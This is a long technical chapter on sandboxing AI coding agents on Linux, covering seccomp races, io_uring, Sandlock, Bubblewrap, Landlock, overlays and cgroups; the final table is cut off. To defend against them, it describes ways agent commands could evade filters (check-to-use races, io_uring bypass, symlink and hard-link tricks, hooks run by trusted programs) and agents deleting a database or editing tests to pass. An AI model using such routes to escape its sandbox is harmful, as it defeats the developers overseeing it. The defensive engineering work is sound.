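The limitation also has a benefit. A filter that only examines plain numbers can't approve a name that changes a moment later. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, analysed this problem after building several versions of Janus, a sandbox that intercepted system calls. A small module in the kernel paused each sensitive call, and an ordinary process decided whether to allow it. Suppose a monitor of this kind lets the invoice test read only the workspace:

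| Step | What happens | File name in the test's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | The monitor reads the name and approves the call | `/workspace/tests/test_invoice.py` |
| 2. Use | The kernel reads the name and opens that file | `/home/developer/login-key` |

Another thread of the test has replaced the name between the two steps. The monitor applied its rule correctly and the kernel carried out the call correctly, but they read different names. This check-to-use race requires memory that threads or processes share, which is normal in modern programs. Arguments that are plain numbers are safe because the kernel copies them from the processor's registers as soon as the call begins.

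Garfinkel's main remedy was to have the Janus module copy names and addresses into kernel memory before they were checked. The monitor checked that copy, and the kernel used the same copy to carry out the call. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

Even after a file name has been copied and checked, a program can change which file it refers to by changing a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another file. Garfinkel describes three attempts to stop this by forbidding certain calls. The first blocked new links to forbidden files, but a program could rename an existing link. The second also blocked renaming links, but a program could still rename the directory that contained one. The third refused to open a path if its last part was a link, but any earlier part could be a link too. File rules are more reliable when the kernel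 enforces them as soon as it has found the actual file, as Landlock does.

Janus also kept its own record of which network protocol each socket used. Its programmers overlooked a system call that duplicates a socket's handle under another number, so a program could make the record wrong and bypass a rule. Although they were experienced with Unix and several other people read the code, nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. Garfinkel advised getting such facts from the kernel instead of keeping a second copy, and this applies equally to anyone writing an execution broker.

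### Passing a call to a supervisor

Since version 5.0, Linux has let a filter refer a system call to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. When the filter returns "notify", the kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the call's number and arguments to the supervisor. If the supervisor has permission to read the program's memory, it can follow the pointers and learn the file name or network address, which the filter can't do. It then sends back a result.

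One possible result is "continue", which tells the kernel to run the original call. The kernel then reads the program's memory again, so the race returns. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about a call. The kernel developers intended it for jobs such as attaching a disk for a container that isn't allowed to do so itself. A supervisor may let a call continue only if some other control would stop a harmful version of it.

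A supervisor can avoid the race by never letting the original call run. It copies the arguments once, checks the copy, performs the operation itself and returns the result to the program, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. For example, if the program tries to open a file, the supervisor can open it and add the open file to the program's list of file descriptors.

The supervisor could still read the wrong data in two cases. The program may exit while it waits, and the kernel may give its process ID to a new process, whose memory the supervisor would then read. A signal can also interrupt the call, after which the program may reuse the memory that held the arguments. The supervisor therefore has to confirm that the call is still waiting after it reads the arguments and before it uses them. It must also act within the program's permissions, or the program could use it to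 exceed them (the confused deputy problem).

### Operations that bypass the filter

Programs that read and write a lot of data can use io_uring, a Linux feature that reduces the number of system calls. The program lists many operations, such as "open this file" and "create a socket", in a queue that it shares with the kernel. A single system call can then start the whole batch. The seccomp filter runs on that call but can't inspect the operations, because they are in memory. If the billing filter allowed io_uring, the invoice test could create an internet socket without making the `socket` call that the filter blocks.

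Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, acknowledged the complaint in January 2026. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (Axboe, 2026), he explained that seccomp works when a call's number and arguments are enough to decide whether to allow it, and that otherwise Docker and similar software can do little except disable io_uring completely. Docker does disable it. For containerd, another program for running containers, *seccomp default test* fails if any io_uring call appears on the default allowlist. Lix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, also blocks io_uring because it can't allow some of its operations and block others. In the same set of changes, Lix switched to an allowlist and began to treat any failure to install its filter as fatal.

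Linux now offers finer control through separate filters for io_uring operations. Axboe submitted them in February 2026, and according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*, Linus Torvalds merged them four days later for Linux 7.0. The kernel copies an operation's data before running the filters, so another thread can't change the data after it is checked and before it is used. As with seccomp, child processes inherit the filters and can only add to them.

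Each filter covers one type of operation, and an option blocks every type that has no filter. According to liburing's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter for new sockets receives the socket's family, type and protocol, so the billing job's rule about local connections would work here too. The details for opening a file include whether it is being opened for reading or writing, but not its name. Filters don't apply to queues that existed before the filters were installed, so the launcher has to close any queue it has inherited.

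Blocking io_uring is still better for the billing job. `pytest` doesn't need it, and Docker says it blocks io_uring because of past kernel flaws that let programs break out of containers. Filters on individual operations don't fix such flaws, although they may keep programs from reaching some of the affected code.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) combines these mechanisms in a sandbox for agents on a developer's own machine. Wang and Zheng wanted it to run without administrator rights and to start quickly, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Its main part has about 7,000 lines of Rust. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the program as open source.

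Sandlock applies each rule at the earliest point where the necessary information is available. Some rules are fixed before the command starts, such as which directories it may read, which network ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock turns these into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces by itself. Other rules depend on a value known only while the command runs, such as the address it wants to connect to. When the command makes a call covered by one of these rules, the filter notifies a supervisor. If neither method can apply a rule without a race condition, Sandlock blocks the operation. It also will not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

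Suppose the package installer may connect only to the company's package server. Sandlock looks up the server's address at the start and keeps it for the whole run. When the installer tries to connect, the kernel suspends the call. The supervisor copies the destination from the installer's memory, compares the copy with the permitted address and obtains its own handle to the installer's socket. It then makes the connection using its copy. The original call never runs, so changing the destination after the check has no effect.

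Starting a new program is an exception. The supervisor can't replace another process's program on its behalf, so it has to let the original call continue. Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the call's arguments, then reads the arguments before letting the kernel proceed. If it can't freeze those threads and processes, for instance because the machine's settings forbid it, it refuses the call.

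The developer can attach a function that responds to such events by tightening the rules during a run. In the billing job, it can withdraw the network access that the installation needed when `pytest` starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as a boundary, because hostile code can rename a program or contain its own version of it. Their design uses the names only to detect when the work has entered a new phase, and the kernel and the supervisor enforce the new limits. The broker policy for the billing job achieves much the same by giving the installation and the tests separate environments.

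Sandlock's supervisor can also handle file calls itself, redirecting a command's changes to a temporary layer that the developer can inspect and then keep or discard. Sandlock can connect several sandboxes in a chain, so that one stage can read private data without a network connection and pass only its output to the next. The next stage still receives whatever the first one sends, so a hijacked first stage could pass on misleading or secret text.

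Wang and Zheng ran ten checks to see whether the rules worked:

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Denied outside the permitted directories, allowed inside |
| Writing files | Denied outside the permitted directories, allowed inside |
| Connecting to a host | Refused for a host not on the list, allowed for one that was |
| Reading a private directory in a chain of sandboxes | Denied to the stage without permission, allowed to the stage with it |
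| Exceeding the process limit | Sandlock returned an error |
| Exceeding the memory limit | Sandlock ended the process |

All ten checks gave the expected result. That is a useful minimum, but they used ordinary requests with predictable outcomes. They included no determined attempts to exploit a race condition or confuse the supervisor, which are the kinds of attack Janus was vulnerable to.

The speed tests ran on a machine with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, so a hundred such commands would take half a second longer in total. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 writes and 74,200 reads per second with Sandlock, compared with 75,500 writes and 73,900 reads without a sandbox. These differences are within the normal variation between runs.

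The Redis result covers only part of the design because that test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which leave established traffic to the kernel. The delay is much easier to measure when the supervisor has to handle each message. In a separate test of that case, with a small request and reply, the typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The slowest 1 percent took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without Sandlock. These delays don't matter for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. A test that exchanged 10,000 such messages with a database would take about a third of a second longer.

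Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. They ran `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` unmodified after permitting the necessary temporary directories, but they leave a systematic study of other tools to future work. They exclude kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and attacks that deliberately exhaust the kernel's shared resources. Sandlock relies on the kernel to enforce its rules, so code that exploited a kernel flaw like Copy Fail through a permitted call could bypass it. For running hostile programs from many customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

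### Building a profile

Developers usually build an allowlist by running the program with logging on, collecting the calls it makes, and refusing all others. Linux kernel documentation recommends the logging result for this purpose because it spares developers from discovering missing calls one failure at a time. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a tutorial for software that manages containers across many machines, provides three sample profiles that roughly correspond to this process. The first logs every call, the second refuses every call, and the third allows only a list of named calls.

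The log contains only the calls made during those runs. If the disk never filled up and no process crashed, the profile lacks the calls that handle those events. A later version of a library may also use a newer call for the same job. A profile recorded on one laptop can even fail on another. Linux programs can usually read the clock without a system call, through code that the kernel places in their memory, but on some machines they have to make one. Recording is also risky because the kernel still runs the calls it logs. If the new billing package is malicious, its calls will run during the recording and be added to the allowlist.

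A program may keep running after a sandbox refuses one of its system calls. Garfinkel found several common server programs that start as root, then make a system call to reduce their privileges without checking whether it succeeded. If a sandbox refuses that call with an error, the program continues as root. He recommended either allowing such calls or ending the program. Other programs respond to an unexpected error by repeating the call forever, and the developer sees only a test that never finishes.

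A profile works best for a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent chooses its tools as it goes. As Wang and Zheng put it, its behaviour is "generated, not known in advance". Suppose the developer builds a tight profile from a week of successful test runs. Then the invoice test crashes inside a compiled library, and the agent starts a debugger. Debuggers examine other processes through the `ptrace` call, which ordinary test runs would not have used. The filter returns "operation not permitted" without identifying the rule that applied, and the agent may spend several attempts trying to get around what looks like a fault in the machine.

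The developer can refuse the debugger and let the repair stall, or change the profile to allow `ptrace` for every later command. Each exception may be reasonable, but enough of them make a strict profile permissive. On Linux kernels before 4.8, a program allowed to use `ptrace` could also use it to escape a seccomp filter.

For the billing job, it makes more sense to use profiles of different strictness. The package installer is a fixed program with a narrow purpose, so a tight profile may be worth the effort. The agent's shell needs a broad profile, and Docker's default is a good starting point, with added rules that block internet sockets and 32-bit calls. Docker advises against changing the default profile, and careless edits can weaken it, but these rules only remove permissions. A broker can install them as a second filter and leave Docker's profile unchanged.

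The developer should also check that a filter is active. Kubernetes runs privileged containers without one, even if a profile has been chosen. According to its documentation, version 1.34 also applied no filter by default, and administrators had to configure it to use the container software's default profile. The broker's test of the environment before each run can therefore include a harmless call that the profile forbids.

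### Harmful uses of permitted calls

Even a perfect profile can't filter calls by their purpose. `pytest` uses `unlink` to delete its temporary files, and a confused agent can use the same call to delete the billing library. An agent uses `write` both for a correct patch and for one that charges every customer twice. Counting calls doesn't help much either, because cleaning up after a large build can involve thousands of deletions.

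Linux kernel documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". It is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and so the number of kernel flaws it can exploit. This is useful when an agent runs strangers' code, as Copy Fail demonstrated, and adds very little overhead. But it doesn't prevent mistakes that require only ordinary system calls. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request with `curl`, which would have made much the same system calls to download a package. A seccomp filter could have stopped it only by blocking internet connections altogether.

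## Limiting which files a command can read and change

Linux's mount namespaces and Landlock can each let a command read the invoice test but not the developer's login key. A seccomp filter can't distinguish between the two files because it never receives a file's name. The broker's launcher can use a mount namespace to build a view of the file system in which the key doesn't exist, or use Landlock to leave the key visible but have the kernel refuse to open it. Each mechanism covers gaps in the other, and a broker can apply both to the same command.

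### Building a view without the other files

Linux arranges files in a tree, and mounting attaches a directory or disk at some point in it. Processes normally share the same tree, but a process in its own mount namespace has a private set of mounts, which the processes it starts inherit. `pytest` and all the processes under it can therefore have a different tree from the developer's.

Bubblewrap, an open-source program that runs as `bwrap`, builds such trees without administrator rights. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, its manual page, Bubblewrap starts from a completely empty tree in memory, which disappears when the last process exits. The caller lists everything to put in it. A simplified command for the billing job might be:

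```
bwrap --unshare-all --new-session --die-with-parent \
      --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin:/libraries/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /jobs/billing-fix/libraries      /libraries \
      --bind    /jobs/billing-fix/project        /workspace \
      --ro-bind /jobs/billing-fix/project/tests  /workspace/tests \
      --tmpfs /tmp  --proc /proc  --dev /dev  --chdir /workspace \
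      /usr/bin/sh -c "pytest tests/test_inv*.py 2>&1 | tail -n 40"
```

The `--bind` option makes a directory on the laptop appear at a chosen path in the sandbox, and `--ro-bind` does the same but makes it read-only. Bubblewrap applies these options in order, so here it mounts the whole project as writable and then covers the tests with a read-only mount. If the developer swapped those two lines, the writable mount would cover the read-only one and the agent could edit the tests.

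The developer's home directory isn't on the list, so a program that tries to open a key there gets the error "no such file or directory". It can't see the files' names or sizes either. `--unshare-all` also gives the command its own process numbers, and `--proc` mounts a matching `/proc`, the directory where Linux publishes information about running processes. That information includes environment variables, so clearing the command's own variables would achieve little if the command could still read the harness's.

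Bubblewrap's documentation describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes, not a ready-made sandbox, and says the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments". A single option that mounts the whole disk would undo the other restrictions. The documentation also warns that a program may be able to gain privileges through anything mounted inside the sandbox. Its example is the socket for D-Bus, which Linux programs use to exchange messages. Through that socket, a command can get the system's service manager to run something outside the sandbox. Such sockets appear as files in the directory tree, so mounting a large directory can include one unnoticed. Mounting the directory read-only doesn't block access to the socket, because connecting to it doesn't change the file.

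Bubblewrap normally stops if it can't set up the sandbox. The `--not-a-security-boundary` option turns some of these failures into warnings. It is meant for callers that only want to rearrange files, so an execution broker should never use it.

### Refusing access with Landlock

Landlock leaves the tree as it is and restricts what a process may do with the files in it. The kernel's own guide, Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a process creates a ruleset, adds rules to it and then enforces it on itself. In simplified form, the launcher's ruleset for the billing job could be:

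```
handled = read, list, execute, write, truncate, create, delete,
          move between directories, control devices, connect to sockets
rules   = create_ruleset(handled)

add_rule(rules, "/usr",               read, list, execute)
add_rule(rules, "/libraries",         read, list, execute)
add_rule(rules, "/workspace",         read, list)
add_rule(rules, "/workspace/billing", read, list, write, truncate,
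                                      create, delete, move)
add_rule(rules, "/tmp",               the same rights as billing)

set no_new_privs
restrict_self(rules)
```

The first line lists the actions that Landlock blocks unless a rule allows them. Landlock doesn't restrict actions missing from the list, wherever the file is. For example, if the developer forgot "truncate" (cutting a file short), the test could empty files outside the workspace that the account can change. The one exception is moving files between directories, which Landlock blocks by default even if it isn't listed.

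Each rule covers a directory and everything below it. When a process opens a file, the kernel finds the actual file and looks for rules on the path above it. Here are four attempts by the agent's command:

| Attempt | Rules the kernel finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write to `/workspace/billing/invoice.py` | `billing` allows writing | Allowed |
| Write to `/workspace/tests/test_invoice.py` | `/workspace` allows only reading | Refused |
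| Read the developer's login key | None | Refused |
| Read the key through a symbolic link in `/workspace` | None, because the kernel checks the key's real location | Refused |

Rules within a ruleset can only add rights, so a single ruleset can't express the broker's original policy, which made the whole workspace writable except for the tests. If `/workspace` allowed writing, so would every directory inside it. The developer has to allow writing further down, in `billing`, which Salaün also recommends. Bubblewrap can express the exception directly with its second mount.

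An agent could also try to gain rights to a file by moving or linking it into another directory. For example, it could use a hard link to give the read-only invoice test a second name in `billing`, then edit the test under that name. Landlock prevents this by refusing any move or link that would give the agent more rights to a file than it had in the file's original directory.

A process can add more rulesets later, up to a total of 16, but it can never remove one. An action has to satisfy all of them.

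Landlock can't yet restrict some calls that read or change a file's metadata, which matters when a command runs under a developer's own account. The command can use `stat` to find out whether a file exists, how large it is and when it last changed. It can also use `chmod` to change the permissions of any file that the account owns, for instance to make a private document readable by other users of the machine. The launcher can prevent this by running the command under a separate account or in a mount namespace that leaves out the files.

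Landlock strengthens the mount namespace because a process under its file restrictions can't change the mounts. The launcher should therefore build the directory tree before applying Landlock. Salaün lists a Landlock flaw, since fixed, in which moving a directory out of a mounted area could widen a process's access.

### What depends on the kernel version

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and later kernels have added to the actions it can restrict. A program can ask the kernel which version of Landlock it supports. These are the versions that matter most for files:

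| Landlock version | Linux release | What it added | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting | There are no Landlock limits at all |
| 2 | 5.19 | Permission to move files between directories | All such moves fail, even inside the workspace |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncation | A command can empty files outside the workspace |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over special commands to devices | A command can send them to any device it can open |
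| 9 | After 7.0 | Control over connecting to sockets that appear as files | A command can connect to services outside the sandbox |

The last row matters because, on a kernel without version 9, a ruleset that forbids access to everything outside the workspace still doesn't stop a command from connecting to Docker's control socket if the account has permission to use it. Version 9 can block that connection without cutting the invoice test off from its own database, because commands can still connect to sockets created inside the sandbox.

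The table's release numbers, from Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*, are only a guide, because Linux distributors often add newer features to older kernels and an administrator can turn Landlock off at boot. The launcher should query the kernel for the Landlock version instead of inferring it from the release number. Some features are very recent. Salaün's June 2026 edition stopped at version 10, while the October edition includes version 12, which lets a process limit its own use of namespaces and administrator privileges.

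Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports, and his example code prints a message and continues if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a program, such as a document viewer, that restricts itself in case it has bugs. But an execution broker has to fail closed, so it should set a minimum Landlock version and refuse to run commands on a kernel that doesn't support it.

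### A formal specification

A file policy can be short enough to state exactly. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to search and edit files through a shell. They needed to run many commands written by a half-trained model, and they specified their sandbox in four conditions:

```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
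net(P)    = ∅
wall(P)   ≤ T
```

The command's process and all its descendants, together called P, may write only within the task's working directory, W, and read only within W or a fixed set of system directories, R. P has no network connections and must finish within a time limit, T, which was ten seconds in the experiments.

Su and Wen enforced the first two conditions with Landlock. The command can read, list and execute files in every directory in R, and can also write, create and delete files in W. A network namespace blocks outside connections, and a parent process kills the command when time runs out. The sandbox needs neither Docker nor any mounting tools, so it is easy to set up on a shared research machine.

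The published rules don't quite meet these conditions, because the list of rights for W omits truncation. If the sandbox restricts truncation, programs can't overwrite existing files in W in the usual way, which starts by emptying the file. If it doesn't, a command can empty files outside W, which breaks the first condition. The list may abbreviate the real program, but anyone who copies it should add truncation to both the restricted actions and the rights for W. Even then, the conditions hold only for file contents, since Landlock doesn't cover `stat` or `chmod`.

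The specification permits a command that deletes all of W's contents. Su and Wen tried to catch this with a text filter that rejects recursive deletions, but the filter has the usual weaknesses of a denylist. Keeping the original files somewhere else is more reliable.

### Paths and rights for the billing repair

For the billing job, W has to be split, because the agent needs to read the whole project but change only part of it. The installer runs in its own sandbox, with different rights:

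| Path | Shell commands | Package installer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr` | Read, execute | Read, execute | Holds Python, the shell and other system programs |
| `/libraries` | Read, execute | Read, write, execute | Tests need the new package but shouldn't alter it |
| `/workspace/billing` | Read, write | None | Contains the code to repair |
| `/workspace/tests` | Read | None | The agent shouldn't weaken the test to make it pass |
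| Rest of `/workspace` | Read | None | Contains project settings and version history |
| `/workspace/.env` | Read a substitute file | None | The real file holds passwords |
| `/tmp` | Read, write | Read, write | Temporary files, discarded after each command |
| `/dev/null` | Read, write | Read, write | Many programs, including `pytest`, expect it |
| Home directory, service sockets, broker's files | Absent | Absent | The job doesn't need them |

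This is stricter than the broker's original policy, which let the agent write almost anywhere in the workspace, and it causes two problems. Python can't save a compiled copy of each test next to the original, as it normally does, so tests start slightly more slowly. More seriously, the repair adds a package that somebody should record in the project's list of requirements, which is in the read-only part. The developer could add a rule for that one file, since a Landlock rule can cover a single file as well as a directory, but some programs save a file by creating a new one beside it and renaming it, and they would still fail. It is simpler for the agent to mention the new requirement in its final answer and let the developer add it to the list.

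Denying execute permission on files in the workspace stops a command from directly starting a compiled program there, but it doesn't stop Python from running a script, because Python only needs permission to read the file.

### Why reading matters as much as writing

A sandbox that blocked only writes would stop an agent from deleting the developer's documents, but not from reading passwords and access tokens. The PocketOS database was lost after an agent read a file containing an access token. A typical home directory holds many such files. NVIDIA mentions `~/.ssh`, which holds login keys, `~/.aws`, which holds cloud credentials, and `.env` files, which store passwords and tokens for a project's programs to load.

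Limits on which files a command can read should be mandatory for an agent that reads strangers' text. NVIDIA's security team treats limits on writing and on network traffic as mandatory, but only recommends preventing reads outside the workspace. Network limits help because stolen data is useless to an attacker until it leaves the machine, but a secret can leave without a network connection from the sandbox. The harness sends whatever `pytest` prints to the company that runs the model. A secret can also end up in the patch, and a developer who overlooks it there will publish it with the code.

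A command sometimes needs to read a file outside the workspace when it starts, such as a shell settings file. NVIDIA suggests allowing these reads while the sandbox starts up and blocking them afterwards. Landlock suits this because the launcher can add a second, stricter ruleset once setup is complete.

Su and Wen's specification lets a command read all of the workspace, W, which can contain secrets of its own. The billing project's `.env` file, for example, might hold the password for the live database. Bubblewrap can mount a substitute file with harmless values at the same path. If the broker removed the file instead, the tests might fail and the agent might look for a fault that doesn't exist. The version history also needs checking, because it usually still contains passwords that somebody has deleted from the project.

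### Capturing changes before they take effect

Even when permissions are set correctly, the agent can ruin the files it is supposed to edit. A copy-on-write workspace limits this damage by keeping the agent's changes separate from the original files until someone accepts them. On Linux, OverlayFS can do this by stacking directories in layers. The lower layer is the original project, which OverlayFS never changes. The upper layer starts empty and holds the agent's changes. Inside the sandbox, the two layers appear as one ordinary directory.

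The kernel copies a file into the upper layer when a program first changes it, so a large project takes up little extra space. After a repair, the upper layer might contain the following:

| What the agent did | What the upper layer contains |
|---|---|
| Edited `billing/invoice.py` | A complete copy with the edits |
| Created `billing/rounding.py` | The new file |
| Deleted `billing/old_rates.py` | A marker that hides the original |

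The upper layer is also a complete list of what changed. Version control gives a similar list, but it usually leaves out files it is configured to ignore. The developer reviews the changes and then either copies them into the project or deletes the layer.

Bubblewrap can capture a command's changes in two ways. With `--overlay`, changes go to a directory that the caller names, so the developer can inspect them later. With `--tmp-overlay`, they go to temporary memory that neither the sandbox nor the laptop can reach directly, and they disappear when the command ends. This second option suits a trial run where only the output is needed. Sandlock also captures changes, through its supervisor.

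Landlock treats the merged directory and the layers beneath it as separate trees. A rule for the original project directory has no effect on the merged one, so the developer has to write rules for the directory that the command uses.

Accepting the changes is risky because it happens outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions. If the agent left a symbolic link in the upper layer and the copying program followed it, the program could overwrite a file anywhere in the developer's account. The program should copy links as links or reject them. It should also check that the original files still match the versions the agent started from. Otherwise, it could erase an edit the developer made to `invoice.py` while the agent was working.

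Discarding the layer restores only the files in it. If a test emailed a customer or deleted rows from a shared database, those effects remain. A secret that the agent has read also stays exposed, because the model's provider has already received it. The billing agent's shell commands have no network connection, so a rollback undoes nearly all of their effects.

### When a trusted program opens the agent's files

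A sandbox restricts the agent's processes, but the files they write remain after the processes end. Other programs on the laptop then read those files with the developer's full permissions. An editor may start programs listed in a project's settings, and version control software can run scripts called hooks when the developer commits a change. If the agent can write those settings or hooks, it can choose what runs outside the sandbox without breaking a rule itself. The editor or version control software is then a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into misusing its permissions.

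In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Pillar Security had found weaknesses of this kind in four popular coding agents (*Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*).

NVIDIA says the operating system must block an agent from writing to files outside its workspace. Many shells run the commands in a file such as `~/.zshrc` every time they start, and a changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect a developer's data to an attacker. The company wants organisations to keep a list of sensitive paths that nobody can unlock by approving a prompt. A user may approve individual writes to other files outside the workspace.

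The agent may write freely inside the workspace, except to its own configuration files and the editor's. These include the standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, the commands that start local tool servers, and hooks. NVIDIA would let a person edit these files by hand but would not let the agent change them, even with approval. An attacker who alters the standing instructions can influence every later session, and a malicious hook in a shared project can reach everyone who downloads the project.

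That strictness is right for hooks and agent settings, which a repair rarely needs to change. But a list of protected files is a denylist, so it can miss files such as the settings file of a new editor extension. A read-only mount over an existing file also doesn't stop the agent from creating a different one beside it. Some files are both code and configuration, such as `conftest.py`, which `pytest` runs automatically and which is an ordinary part of many test suites.

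The billing job avoids most of this by listing what the agent may write instead of what it may not. The agent can create files only in `billing` and `/tmp`, so it can't add a settings file at the top of the project, whatever the file is called. The broker can apply the same rule again when the developer accepts the changes, and hold back anything that isn't a Python file in `billing`. The agent should also work on a copy or an overlay, because an editor open in the real project directory could read a new file within a second, before anyone had reviewed it.

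NVIDIA also recommends putting the editor itself, with its hooks and extensions, in a sandbox. This protects against settings files that other controls miss, but it is burdensome for a developer who uses the same editor for everything else. Opening unreviewed changes in a plain text viewer is an easier precaution.

File rules can't protect the developer from the patch once it runs outside the sandbox. Before running it there, the developer should read it and look especially for code that starts other programs, opens network connections or reads files that a billing library doesn't need.

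## Limits on memory, processor time, processes and duration

A command that can reach only the billing project can still bring the laptop to a halt. If the agent's edit to `invoice.py` creates an endless loop, the test may fill the memory, keep every processor busy or write until the disk is full. Linux limits most of this with control groups (cgroups), which are sets of processes whose combined use of a resource the kernel measures and limits. The broker creates a cgroup for each command and writes the limits to special files. Sandlock, which needs no administrator rights, uses its supervisor instead of cgroups to enforce memory and process limits.

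The launcher has to join the cgroup before it starts the shell. New processes begin in their parent's cgroup, so `pytest` and every process it starts share one set of limits. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, memory stays counted against the group in which a process first used it, so moving a running test into the cgroup would leave its earlier use uncounted. The command must also have no write access to the limit files, or it could raise its own limits.

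### What happens at each limit

Some limits slow a command down, some make one of its operations fail, and some end it:

| Limit | What it prevents | What happens when the command reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Gradual growth that starves other programs | The kernel slows the processes and takes back what memory it can |
| `memory.max` | Memory use beyond a fixed amount | The kernel kills one or all of the processes |
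| `cpu.max` | One command occupying every processor | The processes wait for the next period |
| `pids.max` | Programs that endlessly start copies of themselves | Starting another process fails with an error |
| `io.max` | Heavy disk traffic that slows other programs | The kernel delays reads and writes |
| Disk space | A full disk | Writing fails with an error |
| Open files | Running out of file handles | Opening another file fails with an error |
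| Output size | Endless output filling the log or the prompt | The broker discards the rest |
| Wall-clock time | Commands that never finish | The broker kills everything |

When a group's memory use reaches `memory.high`, the kernel can free memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files that it can read from the disk again. It never kills a process for passing this limit, and in extreme conditions memory use can keep rising. The Linux kernel documentation recommends `memory.high` where an outside program monitors the group and can grant more memory or end the work. Without such a program, a test that leaks memory might run very slowly until it reached its time limit.

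When a group's memory use reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't reduce it, the kernel kills a process in the group. It might kill the test's database and leave `pytest` running. The agent would then see a lost connection error and look for a fault in the database code. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group. The broker can then read the group's event counters and tell the agent that the test ran out of memory.

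The `cpu.max` file sets an amount of processor time and the period it covers, both in microseconds. `200000 100000` allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, the equivalent of two processors. A test that needs more takes longer but still gives the right answer, unless it has its own time limit. The `pids.max` limit applies to threads as well as processes, so a program with many threads can reach it sooner than a developer expects.

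`io.max` limits the speed of disk traffic but not the space it fills. At 50 MB a second, a 60-second command can still write 3 GB, and so can the next one. Some writes can also escape the limit, because programs usually write to memory and the kernel copies the data to disk later. Linux attributes these delayed writes to the right cgroup only on certain file systems, including ext4, Btrfs and XFS.

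Limiting disk space requires a separate control, such as a fixed-size file system for the workspace. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk. The researchers then set limits. If `/tmp` is in memory, as in the Bubblewrap example, its files count towards the memory limit, so a test that fills `/tmp` can fail for lack of memory.

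Output needs its own limit because other software stores it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs its agents' sandboxes. One agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes because it was recording all output for users to read later.

The older Unix mechanism that limits open files can also limit memory, but it applies to each process separately. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the researchers ran agents on a machine with 64 GiB of memory and limited each process to about 5.7 GiB of address space. This stops a single runaway program, which was their aim, but twelve processes at the limit could exceed the machine's memory. A cgroup can limit the total memory used by all the processes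 in it.

A time limit stops commands that hang while using almost no resources. By default, Docker's shell tool gives a command no terminal, so a `sudo` command that needs a password waits for input that can't arrive. It uses no processor time while it waits, and only the 30-second limit ends it. Servers have to run for longer, and Docker provides a separate tool for background jobs.

The broker should test these limits before relying on them. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a study of agents managing streams of work, each container had a memory limit of 8 GiB that the system recorded but did not enforce, and measured use sometimes exceeded it. Running a small program that tries to exceed the limit would reveal this in seconds.

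### Stopping every process

Killing only the shell when the 60 seconds run out can leave `pytest` and the database it started running. A surviving process can change the patch or occupy a network port that the next test needs. It can also hold the output channel open, so a broker that waits for the output to end would wait forever.

Unix process groups let one signal reach several processes. But any program can leave its group by starting a new session, as many servers do when they move to the background. Listing all the descendants and killing them one at a time can also miss some, because a process can start another after the broker has read the list.

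Cgroups solve both problems. When the broker writes 1 to the file `cgroup.kill`, the kernel kills every process in the cgroup and any cgroups beneath it. This includes processes that are being started at that moment, and no process can escape by moving to another cgroup. The broker then waits until the cgroup is empty before releasing the workspace.

This doesn't affect work that the command handed to another service. If the command used the Docker service to start a container, that container runs outside the cgroup, which is another reason to keep service sockets out of the sandbox. Similarly, killing a database client may not cancel the query it sent to a remote server.

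A killed program also cannot clean up after itself, so it may leave a half-written file. If the package installer is killed partway through, `/libraries` may contain a broken package that makes later tests fail for no obvious reason. The broker can avoid this by installing into a fresh copy of `/libraries` and keeping the copy only if the installer finishes.

Some platforms keep a sandbox running between commands so that the agent can use a server it started earlier. These platforms need to limit the sandbox's lifetime as well as the duration of each command. DeepSeek's platform ends the whole process tree when a shell session closes, and reclaims a sandbox when its time limit passes. The example in the DSec paper stops a sandbox after 300 seconds without activity.

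### When limits are too tight

A limit that is too low makes an agent fail at work it could have done. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with specified memory and processors. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six settings, ranging from killing a container as soon as it exceeded the specification to imposing no limit.

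| Setting | Runs that failed because of infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
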